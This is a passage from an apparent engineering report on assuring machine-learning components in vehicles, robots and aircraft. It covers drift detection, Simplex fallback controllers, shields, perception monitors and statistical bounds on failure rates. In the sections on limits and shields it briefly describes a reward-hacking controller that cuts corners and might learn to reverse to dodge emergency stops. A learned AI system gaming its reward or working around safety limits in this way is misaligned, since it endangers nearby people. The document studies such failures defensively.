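According to the theory, D3M also fails, however much data it has, when the possible versions already disagree with the model at least as much on normal inputs as they can on the new ones. The chance of an alarm then stays around the false-alarm rate, even though some version disagrees more than it used to. Training a more accurate model makes this failure less likely.

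A more practical worry for the camera model is that the sampled versions differ only in their last layer. If the earlier layers fail to detect a person in fog, every version receives the same features, and they may all predict an empty aisle.

### Replaying a change on labelled data

The right response to a drift alarm depends on what caused it. Leest and colleagues describe a website whose logs suddenly show fewer visits from younger users. A marketing campaign for older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, which requires no action. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, which calls for retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the logs, which an engineer should repair.

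*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (October 2026) distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline. Its example is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If subscribers listen less, recorded activity falls and more of them leave. If the software fails to match subscribers to their listening records and fills in zeros, recorded activity also falls, but nobody is more likely to leave.

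Two common methods estimate performance without new labels, but each suits only one of these causes. Importance weighting gives more weight to old, labelled subscribers who resemble the new ones, which suits a change in the population. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and carries over the old outcomes, which suits a fault in the data. The table shows how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity.

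| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching failed for half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

With the wrong assumption, or with both causes at once, the estimates were worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

Counterfactual model testing reproduces a data fault and a change in the population on old data with known outcomes. Suppose the software fails to find the age of 60% of new subscribers and enters 33 instead. The engineers replace the age with 33 in 60% of the old records. They then reweight all the old records to match the new subscribers' countries and activity, which the fault did not affect. They run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. They repeat the test without the fault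 to find out how much a repair would improve the predictions.

On twelve public data sets with simulated missing values, this method estimated the F1 score with an average error of 2.6 points out of 100, compared with 4.8 for assuming no change, 4.0 for importance weighting and 12.2 for optimal transport. For loan defaults with missing values, however, assuming no change was slightly more accurate, with an error of 2.9 against 3.4.

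A simulated 12-week run of the subscription model shows how this could help engineers choose repairs. Labels arrived after 37 days, and the researchers introduced five faults. In week 6, an engineer who went by the size of the change would have repaired the software's failure to match many subscribers to their profiles, which would have gained little. Correcting a faulty list of payment methods would have gained the most.

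In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance unrelated to the introduced faults. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled in a week, and the researchers could not establish why. If the cause was concept drift, reweighting could not have reproduced the fall. The researchers also assumed that engineers had correctly identified each fault, although the estimates remained useful when engineers had identified only some of the faults.

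The experiments used tables of data, but the approach could work for machines too. If a camera's new firmware compresses images more heavily, engineers can compress the labelled test images in the same way and rerun the camera model on them. If the machine's control system records that someone raised the carriage's speed to 1.5 m/s, engineers can also change the label of every old reading between 1.0 m and 1.9 m to "brake". Running the model on the relabelled readings would reveal, before the carriage hit anyone, the 5% error rate that no monitor of the inputs and outputs could detect.

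## Runtime monitors, operating limits and fallback

A drift detector that compares many cases may need hours or weeks of data, which is too slow for a vehicle that has a second or two to avoid hitting someone. To protect people while an AI component is failing, the system around it has to respond to a single bad output. Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists three ways to build such a system: a mechanism that detects problems and switches to another channel, a supervision function that keeps behaviour within safe limits, and redundancy with diverse components.

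### Switching to a simpler controller

The best-known switching design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to test new controllers on critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a runtime monitor that switches between them.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but cannot verify a faster one. They restrict the fast program so that it can only reorder the items in a list, not add, delete or change them, and then check that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct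 whatever the fast program does.

Commands to a machine are harder to check, because the right command may be unknown. Simplex's monitor therefore allows a command only if it would leave the machine in a state from which the safe controller can recover. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

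*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that a system may not have caused harm yet but already be unable to avoid it. Suppose, as before, that the warehouse vehicle needs 0.5v + v²/2 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s. At 2 m/s it needs 3 m, so if it is 2 m from a person, a collision is inevitable. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the vehicle can travel 0.2 m between checks, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback at 3.2 m.

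This protection reduces performance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller is deliberately less capable so that engineers can analyse it. The learned controller is also limited to states from which the safe one can recover. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) enlarge this set of states by choosing among several safe controllers. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller.

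Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the learned controller. The traditional design never does, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), which adds a way to switch back. If the monitor returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the machine may switch rapidly between the two controllers and wear out its brakes or motors. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs that keep the backup controller active until a separate release condition is met, such as an operator's approval. They also recommend filters that change each command as little as possible, which should give smoother control. Jäger and colleagues disagree about the smoothness and list rapid switching among the drawbacks of such filters.

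Simplex works whether the learned controller's bad command comes from reward hacking, drift or a programming error, but it needs a correct measurement of the machine's state. If the distance to the nearest person comes from the camera model and that model misses the person, the monitor receives data showing an empty aisle and leaves the learned controller in control.

### Limits that do not depend on the reward

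A supervision function can block only the learned controller's dangerous actions and leave the rest unchanged. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls this a shield. Software computes the shield in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of how the environment can respond. The shield either gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces any unsafe action the controller chooses.

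One of the paper's examples is a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because a tank at 94 litres could reach 100 before the valve was allowed to close.

A shield does not use the reward in this calculation, so it can limit reward hacking. Suppose a laser scanner on the warehouse vehicle measures the clear distance ahead, and a supervision function limits the speed so that the vehicle can always stop within that distance. The corner-cutting controller could then no longer take blind corners fast, even those that staff had not marked on a map.

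The limit protects only against the hazards it covers. The corner-cutting controller had one collision per 1,000 hours. If 90% of its collisions came from speed at blind corners and the limit prevented all of these, it would still have one collision per 10,000 hours, ten times the careful controller's rate. The remaining collisions might happen in reverse, for example, because the scanner faces forwards. If the controller trains with the limit in place, it may learn to reverse more often to avoid emergency stops.

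The company also cannot remove the shield after training. Alshiekh and colleagues explain that a controller may keep choosing unsafe actions because the shield has always replaced them with safe ones.

Concept drift can also affect a shield. If someone fits a larger pipe that supplies 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the level to 102. In the 2017 construction, the shield stops restricting the controller once it detects behaviour that its model rules out. This makes sense in a proof that covers only environments matching the model, but on a real machine such behaviour should trigger a safe stop.

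### Monitors for a perception model

The output of a camera model is a description of a scene, and software cannot check it by calculating where it leads. The model's own confidence score is not a reliable check either, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) warns. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish monitors by what they detect:

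- An operating-domain monitor detects that the system has left its operational design domain, the stated conditions for its use. A thermometer could show that the warehouse vehicle has entered the cold store. Such monitors mostly apply simple rules to other sensors' readings, so engineers can verify them.
- An unfamiliar-input monitor detects inputs unlike the training data, such as a foggy image. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.
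- A model-error monitor looks for signs that the model is wrong about the current input, using the model's outputs or internal values. Researchers call this out-of-model-scope detection.

Unfamiliar inputs and model errors are different things, although many researchers have used one as a stand-in for the other. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the set of inputs for which its answer is correct:

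D_f = {x : f(x) = the correct answer for x}

A perfect model-error monitor would reject every input outside this set and no others. An unfamiliar-input monitor falls short of this because it rejects unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well and accepts familiar ones that the model gets wrong.

Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs of animals and vehicles. The first increase in brightness reduced a model's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected all of these images as unfamiliar would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

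The researchers then simulated a perfect monitor for unfamiliar inputs, which is easy in an experiment because they know which data set each image came from. They used 27 data sets and two neural networks. Even when the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object outside the model's categories, the monitor typically missed more than 7% of the model's errors. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

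The share of missed errors also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 1% of the warehouse's images are foggy, and the camera model is wrong on 10% of these and on 0.1% of the rest. In 100,000 images, it would then make about 100 errors on foggy images and 99 on clear ones. Even a monitor that detected fog perfectly would miss about half of the errors.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out of model scope" in a second sense, for an input whose internal representation in the model lacks the features that the model's answers normally depend on. A monitor built on this definition would also discard an answer that was correct only by chance.

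### An experiment with aircraft landing

Dario and colleagues tested all three monitors on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Software could then use the runway's location in the image to calculate the aircraft's position. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. To count as a match, the predicted and true boxes had to share at least 70% of the total area they covered together.

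The operating-domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within set limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the approach. The unfamiliar-input monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges, and rejected the image if any value was extreme compared with the training images. The model-error monitor recorded the values in the network's last layer for correct detections in training and drew boxes around clusters of these values. In use, it rejected any detection whose values fell outside every box.

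The study used three measures, each as a share of all images. Safety gain is the share where the model was wrong and the monitor rejected it. Residual hazard is the share where the model was wrong and the monitor accepted it. Availability cost is the share where the model was right and the monitor rejected it.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
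| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, but much of this came from rejecting so many images. The unfamiliar-input monitor rejected 19.1% of all images and caught 20% of the errors, which is hardly better than rejecting images at random. The operating-domain monitor rejected 20.5% and caught 23%. Only the model-error monitor did clearly better than chance, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 10.6% of images. With all three in place, the model was still wrong on 17.7% of the accepted images, compared with 20.2% without any monitor.

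The comparison is slightly biased against the operating-domain monitor, which is supposed to reject images from outside the stated conditions even if the model's output for them is correct.

The unfamiliar-input monitor was more useful in a second experiment, in which Dario and colleagues damaged the test images with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. Under the strongest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images. The unfamiliar-input monitor rejected all these errors, while the model-error monitor left a residual hazard of 76.9%. But the unfamiliar-input monitor rejected 99.8% of images even under the weakest noise, although the model was right on about two thirds of them. It also missed most errors under a moderate frosted blur, where the residual hazard fell only from 38.6% to 32.7%.

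Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems. The error rates come from a small detector and a strict test, so a better model might leave fewer errors for the monitors to catch.

### When the model and the monitor fail together

The model-error monitor probably did badly on noisy images because it uses values from inside the network that the noise disrupts. Like a second camera model, a monitor that shares the first model's weaknesses gives less protection than its own test results suggest:

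P(undetected miss) = P(model misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the model misses)

In the customer's dim warehouse, the camera model misses a person in 0.0021 of meetings. Suppose the company adds a monitor that missed 1% of people in a separate test. If that rate also applied to the people the model misses, the result would be:

0.0021 × 0.01 = 0.000021, or one undetected miss in about 48,000 meetings.

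But a monitor can pass that test and still be poor in the dark. Only 1% of the test took place in dim aisles, so a monitor that misses half of the people there and 0.5% elsewhere also has an overall miss rate of about 1%. In the customer's warehouse, it gives:

0.8 × 0.0001 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.001, or one in 1,000.

That is 48 times the first figure. The monitor has only halved the number of undetected misses, because nearly all of them happen in dim aisles.

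Engineers met the same problem in conventional software long before they used neural networks. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) attributes it to the varying difficulty of the situations a system has to handle. If one channel fails, the situation is probably difficult, so the other channel is more likely to fail too, even if a separate team built it. Diversity still helps, but its benefit for a particular system is hard to measure.

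Littlewood and Rushby found an exception for a channel so simple that it may contain no design faults at all. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel has any fault. Assume the worst, that a faulty simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. The probability that both fail is then at most:

p_A × p_B

Assessors can multiply the two probabilities because the simple channel either has a fault or does not, however difficult the demand is. They still have to estimate both, and their doubts about the two estimates may be correlated.

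The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. If assessors were 99% sure the secondary system had no design faults, the bound for the pair would be 0.001 × 0.01, or one failure in 100,000 demands. This bound excludes hardware failures.

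An argument that depends on the monitor plausibly being free of faults doesn't work for a learned monitor, because nobody could plausibly say that of a neural network. It might work for a simple laser scanner that stops the vehicle for any object in its path, provided that the scanner's specification covers everyone who could be there. A scanner mounted at ankle height, for example, can work exactly as specified and still miss a person leaning into the aisle from a ladder.

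Separate channels can also depend on the same part. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists software, communication, calibration and power as possible links between redundant components. Littlewood and Rushby use a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, to show that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse design. They attribute the accident to a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data.

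### From detection to a safe state

A correct alarm can still come too late. If the monitor takes t seconds to raise it, the warehouse vehicle needs this distance to stop:

d = v(t + 0.5) + v²/2

Suppose a person steps out from behind a rack 1.5 m ahead of a vehicle. If the monitor raises the alarm immediately, the vehicle can stop in time from 1.3 m/s. If the alarm takes half a second, the highest safe speed is 1 m/s. The operating limit at corners therefore has to allow for the monitor's delay as well as the braking distance.

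A monitor that raises alarms faster tends to raise more false ones. If it checks ten images a second and wrongly rejects one in 1,000, it will stop the vehicle 36 times an hour. The company could require three rejections in a row. This would remove almost all false alarms if the wrongful rejections were independent, but a smear on the lens may affect every image. It would also delay each genuine alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle travelling at 2 m/s covers another 0.4 m.

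Frequent false alarms can lead people to switch off a safety system. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system on F-16 fighter jets that takes over from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. During its development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary takeover would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Its designers therefore ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions.

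To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and start the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment for recovery. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so a system that acts later does not interfere.

In May 2016 the system saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a tight turn. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, so each second of delay meant losing more than 900 feet on average. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

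A fallback also needs reliable data. If the navigation unit is faulty, the recovery manoeuvre could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The F-16 system therefore does not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed. This prevents a dangerous manoeuvre but leaves the pilot without protection until the fault is gone.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

The warehouse vehicle has an easy fallback because it is usually safe when stationary, but an aircraft in flight has no such state. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circular holding path for aeroplanes and a safe orbit for spacecraft. During operation, software simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state and checks that it reaches the holding path without a collision. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the manoeuvre still passes this check, because once it fails, it is too late to switch. Longer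 manoeuvres are harder to predict because small errors in the starting data can grow.

A holding path only delays the landing, since the aircraft will eventually run out of fuel. A pilot or another system still has to land it without the failed component. If that component is the runway detector, the aircraft needs another way to find its position and has to start using it early, because an airliner flying at 70 m/s covers the last 0.08 nautical miles of the monitored approach in about two seconds.

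Stopping can be dangerous on the ground too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the examples of a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with something. A two-legged robot that cuts power to its motors will fall over, possibly onto a person. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot that has to put down a mug before it can stop safely, which requires a suitable surface within reach. Before the robot resumes work, the system must check that the area is clear, the load is stable and the task still makes sense.

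A stop that is safe for one vehicle may be unsafe for a fleet. If fog from the cold store triggers every monitor at once, 100 stationary vehicles could block the aisles and fire exits, much as Waymo's stalled taxis blocked fire crews in San Francisco. The fallback might therefore be for each vehicle to creep to the nearest parking bay, slowly enough for a bumper switch to stop it without hurting anyone.

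## Bounding the failure rate when conditions may change

Monitors and fallbacks keep some failures from hurting anyone, but engineers still have to show that the remaining rate of dangerous failures is low enough. The most direct evidence is a long test without failures.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a system fails in each of n independent trials with probability p. It then passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

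(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up. If the camera model detects everyone in 1,000 meetings, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 3 people in 1,000.

The same rule applies to failures per hour. To show that a system has fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, a company needs about 30 million hours without a failure. One vehicle would take 3,400 years to collect them, and 100 vehicles would take 34 years. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours.

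Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a system will keep working. If an assessor starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a one-in-eleven chance of running another 10,000. It would have an even chance of running another billion only after the assessor had observed a billion failure-free hours.

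Such targets can be reasonable. Aircraft makers have to keep catastrophic failures of critical systems below one per billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

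Simulation can supply many more test hours. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier argument and agreed that cheap computers had made very long tests feasible. But the main doubt is then whether the simulator and the software that judges each result are right. They also denied that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, although some people had assumed they had. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its owner can afford to collect.

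### The miles needed for driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the rule to road deaths. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

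Real cars will have some fatal crashes, which makes the test much longer. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a company would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer at all. That would take the same fleet about 500 years. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury, or about two months of driving, would be enough to show that the injury rate was no worse than that of human drivers.

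*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by September 2026. This is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance, but it does not settle what Waymo's death rate is, because their calculation assumes one unchanged system. Waymo has changed its software along the way, for example after the San Francisco power cut. Waymo's own comparison covers injuries, and it reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

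The evidence is already strong for common events. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 robotaxi crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. That is about 64 robotaxi crashes, enough to put the true rate between roughly 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles if the crashes were independent. Deaths are several hundred times rarer than crashes of this kind.

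### The assumption that use resembles the test

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials. If the warehouse camera takes ten images a second and each person stays in view for three seconds, 1,000 images may show only 33 people. If the model either detects a person in every image or misses them in every image, the testers have only 33 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 9% instead of 0.3%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for dependence between trials by adding a second unknown, the probability that the system fails again right after a failure.

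The rule also assumes that future use resembles the test, and drift undermines that assumption. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that software could be much less reliable for one user than for another. Nobody knew how to measure the "stress" of an environment, so engineers could not use test results from one environment to predict failures in another.

### Two bounds under drift

Engineers can still bound the new failure rate if they can limit how much the conditions have changed. Suppose that only the inputs change and that no input becomes more than G times as frequent as in the test. G is then the largest density ratio, P_use(x)/P_test(x). With r(x) for the average loss on input x:

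R_use = Σₓ P_use(x) r(x) ≤ Σₓ G P_test(x) r(x) = G × R_test

In the customer's warehouse, dim aisles go from 1% to 20% of meetings, so G is 20. The tested miss rate was 0.0002, which gives a bound of 0.004, about twice the true new rate of 0.0021. The bound is higher because it multiplies every miss by 20, including misses in lit aisles, where meetings have become slightly less common.

A different bound holds for any change, including concept drift. The total variation distance δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any set of cases, where a case is an input together with its correct answer. If each loss is between 0 and 1, moving a share δ of the cases can add at most δ to the average:

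R_use ≤ R_test + δ

For the aisles, δ is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, and the bound is also about 0.19. This is about 90 times the true rate, because the calculation allows for the model missing everyone in the extra dim-aisle meetings.

The table compares the bounds for three changes. In the carriage example, a previously perfect model gives the wrong answer for 5% of readings after someone speeds up the machine. In the fog example, 1% of meetings happen in fog, where the camera model detects no one.

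| Change | True new error rate | Density-ratio bound | Total-variation bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dim aisles | 0.0021 | 0.004 | 0.19 |
| Faster carriage | 0.05 | 0 (wrong) | 0.05 |
| Fog | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |

The density-ratio bound fails for the carriage because the correct answers have changed while the readings are exactly as frequent as before. G is therefore 1, and the formula gives the old error rate. In fog, the bound gives no limit because the test contained no foggy images, so the ratio divides by zero.

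Engineers can extend the bound to cover fog by assuming a miss in every meeting that occurs in fog and adding the share of such meetings to the bound. If the customer's warehouse also has fog in 0.1% of meetings, the miss rate is at most 0.004 + 0.001 = 0.005. A monitor that reliably stops the vehicle in fog removes the extra 0.001.

The total-variation bound is exact for the carriage and the fog, but it is hard to use. To calculate δ for the carriage, the engineers would need to know how many correct answers had changed, and if they knew that, they would already know about the problem. The bound also cannot support a very low failure rate. To keep the increase below one miss in ten million meetings, they would have to show that fewer than one meeting in ten million had changed.

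Both formulas use R_test, which the testers can only estimate. With two misses in 10,000 meetings, the 95% upper limit on R_test is 0.00063, so the density-ratio bound for the darker warehouse is 0.0126, or one miss in 79 meetings. If a test of n meetings has no misses, the bound is 3G/n. With G at 20, a company therefore needs 20 times as much testing to support the same claim as it would if conditions stayed the same.

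### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a model's confidence scores into a decision rule with a chosen error rate. Suppose engineers collect 999 labelled images, each of a different person in a vehicle's path, and record the camera model's confidence that a person is present in each. They then set the vehicle to brake whenever the model's confidence is at least the tenth lowest of these scores.

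If the next person comes from the same distribution, their score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The vehicle fails to brake only if the score takes one of the ten lowest places, so the miss rate is at most 1%. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will make the vehicle brake for many empty aisles.

But the 1% is an average over everyone. If 1% of the people in the calibration images were in dim aisles, the vehicle could miss all of them and still meet the guarantee. In the customer's warehouse it would then miss 20% of people.

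A weighted version of the method weights each calibration image by its density ratio. Images from dim aisles then count 20 times as much, and the threshold falls until the expected miss rate is back to 1%. This restores the guarantee if the engineers know the density ratios, the correct answers have not changed and no new kinds of input have appeared. But with only about ten dim-aisle images among the 999, the new threshold depends heavily on which ten people they happened to photograph.

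Another version adjusts the threshold during operation. The vehicle becomes more cautious after every miss and slightly less cautious after every detection, so the long-run miss rate approaches the target even under concept drift. The method needs a label for every case, and it responds only after the vehicle has missed someone. A target of 1% allows 100 misses in 10,000 encounters, and they could all happen on the same foggy night.

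All of these versions still require long tests. With n calibration cases, the lowest miss rate that the basic method can guarantee without braking for everything is 1/(n + 1). To guarantee a miss rate of one in ten million, the engineers would need about ten million labelled examples of people.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 3/n rule does not use what engineers knew about a system before the test. A Bayesian assessor includes this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But a complete prior gives a probability for every possible rate, and hardly anyone could justify them all.

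Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few prior beliefs. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), these are a confidence θ that the failure rate meets an engineering goal ε, and the lowest failure rate that is physically possible. Many priors fit these beliefs, and the method uses whichever one gives the least confidence in the claim after the test.

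Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most p, and the test has no failures. The worst prior then places probability θ exactly at the goal ε and the rest just above p, where the test can hardly distinguish an unacceptable system from an acceptable one. The assessor reaches 95% confidence after about this many trials:

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's question, with the goal that the cars be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to claim that they are as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million lies between the two, but their 95% confidence has a different meaning, which is that a car worse than human drivers would have at most a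 5% chance of passing the test.

The required mileage depends heavily on the prior. At θ = 95% it is zero, because the assessor believed the claim strongly enough before the test.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior partly on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify conventionally. A good record in past projects is weaker evidence. If a development method has succeeded in all n past projects and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 formula puts the chance that it will succeed again at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten projects. That assumes somebody has established that all ten systems were reliable enough. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what they could conclude about a system's reliability when its developers had followed the standard's recommended practices.

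In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem similarly said that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer as assessors specify more of the prior.

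The method requires much more evidence once failures occur. Suppose a fleet has had 43 deaths and its owner wants to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. Even with 90% prior confidence, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

### Carrying evidence to new conditions

Zhao and colleagues also asked how much a failure-free record in one city counts as evidence of safety in another. The assessor states a confidence φ that the new city is no more dangerous for the car than the old one. The table assumes 69 million miles without a death in the old city and 90% prior confidence that the car meets the engineering goal there.

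| Confidence φ that the new city is no worse | Further clean miles needed in the new city |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With a doubt of 1%, the new city needs more than a quarter of the original test miles. At 80%, it needs more miles than the old city did, because the assessor's confidence in the engineering goal applied directly only to the old city.

If the assessor has some doubt about the new city, more driving in the old one can eventually make the claim harder to prove. The worst prior allows for the old city being extremely safe and the new one not. A very long clean record makes it more credible that the old city is extremely safe, but provides no evidence against the new one being less safe.

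Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied the idea to a car tested in winter and then used in summer. In their numerical example, difficult conditions made up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and they set φ at 90%. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate was below one in 1,000 scenarios was 84% without any winter evidence and 90% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Those winter scenarios had about the same effect on confidence as 120 summer ones.

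The weak point is that the step from 14% and 9% to 90% confidence is still a judgment. Summer has fewer difficult scenarios of the kinds the engineers listed, but a low evening sun could still cause failures they never considered.

The method also helps little when conditions get harder. Nobody would be confident that the camera model is as safe in the customer's dim warehouse as in the test. If φ is no higher than 1 − θ, Zhao and colleagues' theorem gives a worst-case confidence of zero, however long the system ran without failure in the old conditions.

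Operational records also have to show what kind of error occurred. Four errors in a warehouse log of 50,000 decisions could be four needless stops or four failures to detect a person. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims if they record when a monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. This can happen even when assessors try to use the logs conservatively.

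Such caution can backfire partly because no single prior is the most pessimistic for every question. Zhao and colleagues warn that the prior that gives the least confidence in an upper limit may give too optimistic an estimate of the average failure rate.

### Separate failure rates for separate situations

Recalculating the miss rate for a new mix of aisles works better if the testers have tested each kind of aisle thoroughly. Suppose they test 10,000 meetings in lit aisles and find one miss, then test 10,000 in dim aisles and find 100. The 95% upper limits are about 0.05% and 1.2%. For the customer's warehouse, with 20% of meetings in dim aisles, the combined limit is:

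0.8 × 0.0005 + 0.2 × 0.012 ≈ 0.0028

The probability that at least one of the two limits is wrong is at most 10%, so the confidence in the total is at least 90%. The original test had 10,000 meetings, only about 100 of them in dim aisles, and could not support a limit below 0.0126. Doubling the amount of testing and distributing it better lowers the limit by a factor of more than four.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, turn this into a method for updating estimates during operation. Engineers divide the operational design domain into situations, such as "rain, at night". A component can first run in shadow mode, in which it produces outputs that control nothing. For each situation, CUBICS counts the successes r and failures s and estimates the success rate as:

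(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 represent an even prior and matter only when there are few cases. CUBICS also reports an uncertainty of 2/(r + s + 2), which shrinks as cases accumulate. If the system assigns an 80% probability to rain, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. The overall success rate is the average over situations, weighted by how often each occurs in use (the operational profile).

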